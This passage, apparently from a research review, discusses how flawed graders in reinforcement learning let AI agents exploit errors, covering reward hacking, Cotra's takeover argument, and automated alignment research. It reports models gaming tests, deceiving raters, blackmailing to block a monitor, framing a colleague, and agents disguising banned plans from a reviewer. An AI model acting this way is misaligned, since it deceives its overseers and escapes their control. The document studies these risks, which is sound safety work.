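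Occasional grades from a trusted source, such as human experts, could also stop an error from spreading. In one experiment, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems carefully, but not when they chose them at random. Even that many labels may be too few if the trainee can exploit the grader's errors. Egashira and colleagues had to replace their flawed grader with a perfect one at every second step to prevent collapse, and even then the trainee kept producing the phrase that the flawed grader rewarded.

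## Does the argument justify trusting the resulting agent?

A coding agent that completes 99.9% of its tasks correctly is good enough for a developer who only wants a capable agent. Whether to let it work unsupervised depends on what it does in the other 0.1%. Users can tolerate random typos, but not an agent that copies passwords whenever it works on an unmonitored server.

### Average and worst-case standards

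A grader that is right often enough on average can make an agent more capable. But trusting the agent requires a grader with no errors that the agent can learn to exploit, however rare those errors were before training.

Ruling out rare errors takes many spot checks. If a developer audits *n* randomly chosen accepted attempts and finds no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. Ruling out an error that occurs in one accepted attempt in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean audits, and further training can make the error more common afterwards.

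Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when reward and correctness move in opposite directions. Their grader accepts every correct attempt and some wrong ones. If *p* is the share of attempts it accepts and *q* is the share of accepted attempts that are wrong, the share of all attempts that are correct is *C* = *p*(1 − *q*). This changes at the rate

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=(1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}-p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

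The first term is the gain from having more attempts accepted, and the second is the loss from accepted attempts getting worse. Suppose the acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong rises from 10% to 50%. The reward rises by 60%, but the share of all attempts that are both accepted and correct falls from 45% to 40%.

Moya and colleagues also prove that no one can detect this problem from the training record alone, meaning the tasks, the attempts, the verdicts and everything computed from them. The record would be the same if all the accepted attempts had been correct, because training never used the true answers. A person who reads the attempts may still spot mistakes, but only by using knowledge that the grader didn't supply.

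Their remedy is to audit some of the accepted attempts and use the results to correct the training updates. In their experiments, this reduced accepted errors and increased correctness. But the audits have to be more reliable than the grader, and a developer whose best grader is weaker than the agent may struggle to find a better auditor.

### Behaviour and motive

A perfect grader of behaviour would still leave the agent's motive uncertain. Motive here means whatever the agent's behaviour would continue to serve if doing the task and winning approval required different actions. Compare an agent that aims to do the task with one that aims at approval:

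| Situation | Agent that aims to do the task | Agent that aims at approval |
|---|---|---|
| The grader is accurate | Does the task and earns full reward | Does the task and earns full reward |
| The grader has an error that the agent recognises | Does the task and may lose reward | Exploits the error and earns full reward |
| Nobody will grade the work | Does the task | Has no reason to do the task |

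When the grader is accurate, both agents get the same reward, so training doesn't favour either. When the grader has a recognisable error, training favours the agent that aims at approval. If the error costs the other agent its reward on ten tasks in 1,000, the difference in average reward is 1%, but it always favours the same agent. Work that nobody grades can't contribute to training.

Researchers sometimes build such ties into experiments. In *SimHack* (2026), a model earns 0.5 points for code that compiles and 3 more if the code passes either the real tests or a weaker check. In one version, the prompt mentions a testing function without showing it, and the weaker check runs whatever function of that name the model wrote. Solving the problem and writing a fake test therefore both earn 3.5 points. The researchers can run the real tests to see whether the model solved the problem, but no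 comparable test exists for the model's motive.

A developer could ask the agent for its reasons and grade its explanation. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* how this can fail even when the true reasons are known. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to explain why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request. Because the program's rules were explicit, they could calculate exactly which features of the request had determined the decision.

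One grader checked only whether the model named the right decision. It was no better than chance at telling faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and it soon accepted every attempt, so 137 of the 150 training steps taught the model nothing. Another grader checked whether the features in the explanation were sufficient to determine the decision. The model learned to list extra features, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its score from this grader reached 0.94, while its true faithfulness fell from 0.73 to 0.67. Training on exact grades instead raised faithfulness to 0.87.

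These explanations were about a simple program. Nobody can yet calculate the true reasons for a language model's own decisions in the same way, so graders would have nothing exact to compare the model's explanations with.

### Cotra's argument

Ajeya Cotra, an AI risk researcher who now works at METR, developed this problem into an argument about AI takeover. Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures* (2022) imagines a company that trains a model called Alex on many difficult tasks, using human ratings as rewards. The company races to build the most powerful model it can and takes only obvious safety precautions. The argument then goes as follows:

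1. To succeed at such varied tasks, Alex becomes a good planner and learns how its training works and what its raters believe.
2. The raters make systematic mistakes, so deceiving them sometimes earns more than honesty does.
3. Training therefore pushes Alex towards what Cotra calls "playing the training game": looking as good as possible to the raters and deceiving them when that pays.
4. This does limited damage while people are in control. Once many copies of Alex are doing research faster than people can follow, seizing control becomes a better way to secure reward, or to achieve most other goals.

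In her example of a rater's mistake, the Catholic Church trains Alex in the 1400s. If Alex discovered that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would get more reward by hiding the discovery. More careful raters would remove some opportunities for deception, but Alex would still gain from finding the rest. Punishing a failed attempt to seize control might only teach Alex to wait for a better chance.

One objection Cotra considers is that honesty may be simpler to learn than deception, so a model would learn it first. She thinks it is risky to rely on this when deception earns more reward. She accepts that honesty and playing the training game would earn the same reward if developers removed every opportunity to increase reward through deception. She suspects that playing the training game would still be more likely, but doesn't defend that view in the essay.

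Another objection is that Alex might want to help people. Cotra grants that this is more likely than an arbitrary goal, since a drive to help would earn reward early in training. But a helpful Alex would still have to deceive its raters to earn full reward, so its behaviour in training wouldn't distinguish it from a model with other goals. A further objection is that Alex might have moral rules against seizing power. Cotra replies that people under another group's near-total control might rebel without being psychopaths.

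The argument gives good reason to think that high reward is poor evidence of good motives, but it supports the prediction of takeover less strongly. A trainee might learn a collection of narrow tricks, such as padding its answers, without forming a general aim of winning approval. What a model learns from exploiting its grader is partly an empirical question, which researchers have begun to test.

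### What models learn from reward hacking

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The instructions hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test ran. In runs where the model learned to cheat, it ended up doing so nearly 100% of the time. They then tested the models in unrelated situations, including one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, and another where it could frame a colleague to expand its own role. Models that had learned to cheat behaved worse across the evaluations than models trained without the loopholes.

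This replicated a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose models also sabotaged safety research and pretended to be aligned. *Shallow Beliefs* also confirmed that developers can prevent the spread simply by telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting. One of the study's prompts included the words "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case". The models still learned to cheat, but otherwise behaved about as well as models that hadn't.

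So two models can behave the same way in training, earn the same kind of reward, and still behave very differently elsewhere. This supports Cotra's claim that rewards don't determine motives. It is also evidence that exploitable grades don't inevitably lead to broad misalignment, because adding one instruction prevented it here.

Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model beforehand that cheating was acceptable, by training it on about 56,000 synthetic documents. In interviews and debates, the model appeared to believe this. But after it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that hadn't seen the documents. A developer who relied on what the model said about cheating would have wrongly predicted how learning to cheat would affect its misalignment.

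The evidence on inoculation is mixed. Jose and Stastny report that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models cheated almost all the time when the training prompt included an extra sentence about passing the test, and hardly ever when it didn't. This is useful if the sentence never appears in use, but the models can still cheat in the right context. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes this as a general risk of common interventions, which can hide misbehaviour until something triggers it.

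Some evidence also comes from a commercial model family. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) followed a model related to OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to cheat on programming tests. During training, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools, while a comparison model became less deceptive.

The cheating in these studies was blatant, and in *Shallow Beliefs* the instructions described it. A weak judge might instead reward a slightly overconfident answer, or a padded one like those that deceived the gold judges. Such subtle exploits might lead to less misbehaviour elsewhere if the effect depends on whether the model treats its own behaviour as cheating, but they would also be harder to notice. These models also did not carry out the kind of long-term deception Cotra describes, since ordinary tests exposed their misbehaviour.

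### Can people evaluate alignment research?

Leike hopes to use AI systems for alignment research and have people evaluate the results. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to an October 2025 interview with Cotra, AI companies describe redirecting AI labour to safety as their strategy, but none has committed to a specific share.

Supporters argue that if people couldn't recognise a good alignment proposal, good proposals from human researchers would be useless too. Critics reply that flawed human proposals mostly contain honest mistakes, while training selects AI proposals for looking good to reviewers. Suppose 10 of 100 proposals are sound and the other 90 contain honest mistakes, and a reviewer accepts half of the sound ones and 5% of the flawed ones. About 53% of the accepted proposals are then sound, but this falls to 10% if training makes the flawed proposals as convincing as the sound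 ones.

Supporters answer that the difficulty of fooling a reviewer depends on how long the review takes. Fooling a reviewer who reads for an hour is easier than doing good work. One supporter expected the balance to shift quickly once reviewers have much longer and can consult well-informed critics. Sceptics point to philosophy, where convincing arguments with hidden flaws can survive long scrutiny.

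In an exchange about the proposal, Leike distinguished two versions of the claim that evaluation is easier than generation. The strong version is that unaided people would accept almost no bad proposals. They might also reject many good ones, but that would be acceptable because an AI system can generate more. Leike thought this version was probably false, though he wasn't certain that it would fail for the first useful systems. He was more optimistic about the weaker version, that people with AI assistance are better at evaluating proposals than at generating them.

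#### Errors without sabotage

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that this plan could fail even if no AI system tries to sabotage it. In its hypothetical example, each generation of agents helps researchers estimate whether the next is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. Researchers can't test this directly by giving a dangerous agent the chance to do serious harm, so they have to use indirect evidence and judge how relevant it is.

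They also have to combine the evidence, and the overall conclusion could be badly wrong even if every paper is competent. Suppose the chance of scheming starts at 50%, and each of ten papers cuts the odds of scheming by a factor of three. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 3<sup>10</sup>, or about 59,000 to 1. But if they all rely on one assumption that still has a 10% chance of being false, and they are worthless without it, the chance of scheming is about 5%.

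Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to find, because training favours errors that reviewers miss and because agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. Scientists usually correct errors through later experiments, but a mistaken conclusion that an agent is safe could lead to disaster before anyone corrects it.

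Dividing the evaluation into smaller questions may not be enough, because some of those questions will still require difficult judgements. Debate reduced reward hacking in mathematics, but even there the judge was hard to persuade of the truth. When Kenton and colleagues rewarded a critic for leading the judge to the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* acknowledges Leike for reviewing the work, which doesn't mean he endorses it. Both sides think that tasks with clear success criteria are suitable for automation, that unaided human approval won't be a good enough reward for advanced research, and that people will need better methods of evaluation. They still disagree about whether AI assistance can reduce the difficulty of the hard judgements faster than more capable agents increase it. Bowkis and colleagues call it an open question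 how often dividing a judgement into parts makes it easier.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests a sequence that fits this common ground. He would use AI systems for empirical work first, and direct much of that work at better ways to evaluate research, including methods that examine the process behind a result as well as the result itself. He treats scheming as a separate problem, because a scheming AI might deliberately corrupt this work.

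### An experiment with automated researchers

The most relevant test so far is in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. They used agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to find training methods that reduce ten known failures in small models: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealed uncertainty.

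Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and received scores on three to five safety benchmarks. The total score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. The researchers rejected methods that significantly reduced general ability and tested the best ones on a benchmark the agents had never seen. They also used Petri, a program that stages conversations to provoke misbehaviour.

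The agents found methods that helped with all ten failures. The improvements carried over to the unseen benchmarks and to models up to 4.7 times larger, and nearly always to the Petri tests.

For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that, on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

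*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the study's later version, says that the comparison between people and agents isn't direct. The agents could see results and revise their ideas, while the people couldn't. The agents' score is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it benefits from luck. The result shows that agents can search through many methods quickly and cheaply, but not that they have better research judgement than people.

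#### What the benchmarks leave out

The study's success depended on having something to measure. In the first version, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers instead to evaluations specified in advance, and its new title limits the claim to failures that are well characterised. The softer wording is more accurate, because people chose the benchmarks and language models did the scoring on some of them. Improving the score on a single benchmark did not produce a fix that generalised, so the choice of several varied benchmarks mattered.

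The experiment therefore does little to settle the central dispute over evaluating research. The agents had no benchmark for an unknown failure, and nobody had to judge an argument about whether an advanced agent was safe. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers would produce a more capable agent.

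The agents sometimes cheated as well. Monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In some, it disguised a banned plan from the reviewer. None of the flagged methods were among those reported, but it is unknown how much cheating the monitor missed.

An agent's work can be hard for people to evaluate even when the agent has a score to aim at. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three projects at Arcadia Impact in which each run produced a couple of hundred batches of code changes, full of jargon. Researchers who read them often formed mistaken impressions. The agents also sometimes raised the score in ways that missed the purpose of the task. After an earlier experiment, researchers at Anthropic concluded that designing good evaluations was becoming the main bottleneck,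 in place of having and testing ideas.

Chen and colleagues also tried having a weaker model align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 designed training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158 on a general capability index to Sonnet's 156. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best resulting model scored 65% on the Petri alignment tests. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. This is promising, but the models were close in ability, the tests covered the same ten failures, and Sonnet devised the training while Petri supplied the scores.

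### Weakly agentic graders and strongly agentic successors

If weak graders are wrong even on average, they can't train strongly agentic successors. Developers would lose a cheap source of training signal, but there would also be no risk from strong agents trained this way.

Weakly agentic models whose grades are right on average but exploitable could help produce capable agents that nobody has good reason to trust. A grader's lack of ambition wouldn't prevent this. The raters in Cotra's argument mean well, and the argument requires only that they make mistakes Alex can predict. A good record of grading weak agents would also be limited evidence that a grader can handle strong ones, because an agent that loses track of its plans within an hour can pad an answer but can't behave well for months while it waits for an opportunity to misbehave.

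If grades remain reliable even when agents search for errors in the grading, developers would have much better grounds for trusting the resulting agents on work the graders can check. They would still need other evidence about how those agents behave when nobody is checking, which could come from testing how training generalises or inspecting the agents' internal reasoning.

Weakly agentic models may also be able to help make agents more capable before they can help align them. Unlike a judge, the automated researchers had to plan experiments, write code and learn from failed attempts over many hours, so their success is evidence about fairly agentic models. A developer who avoids such models for safety reasons could still use less agentic ones to grade a stronger agent, but might not have an automated researcher able to make that agent safe.
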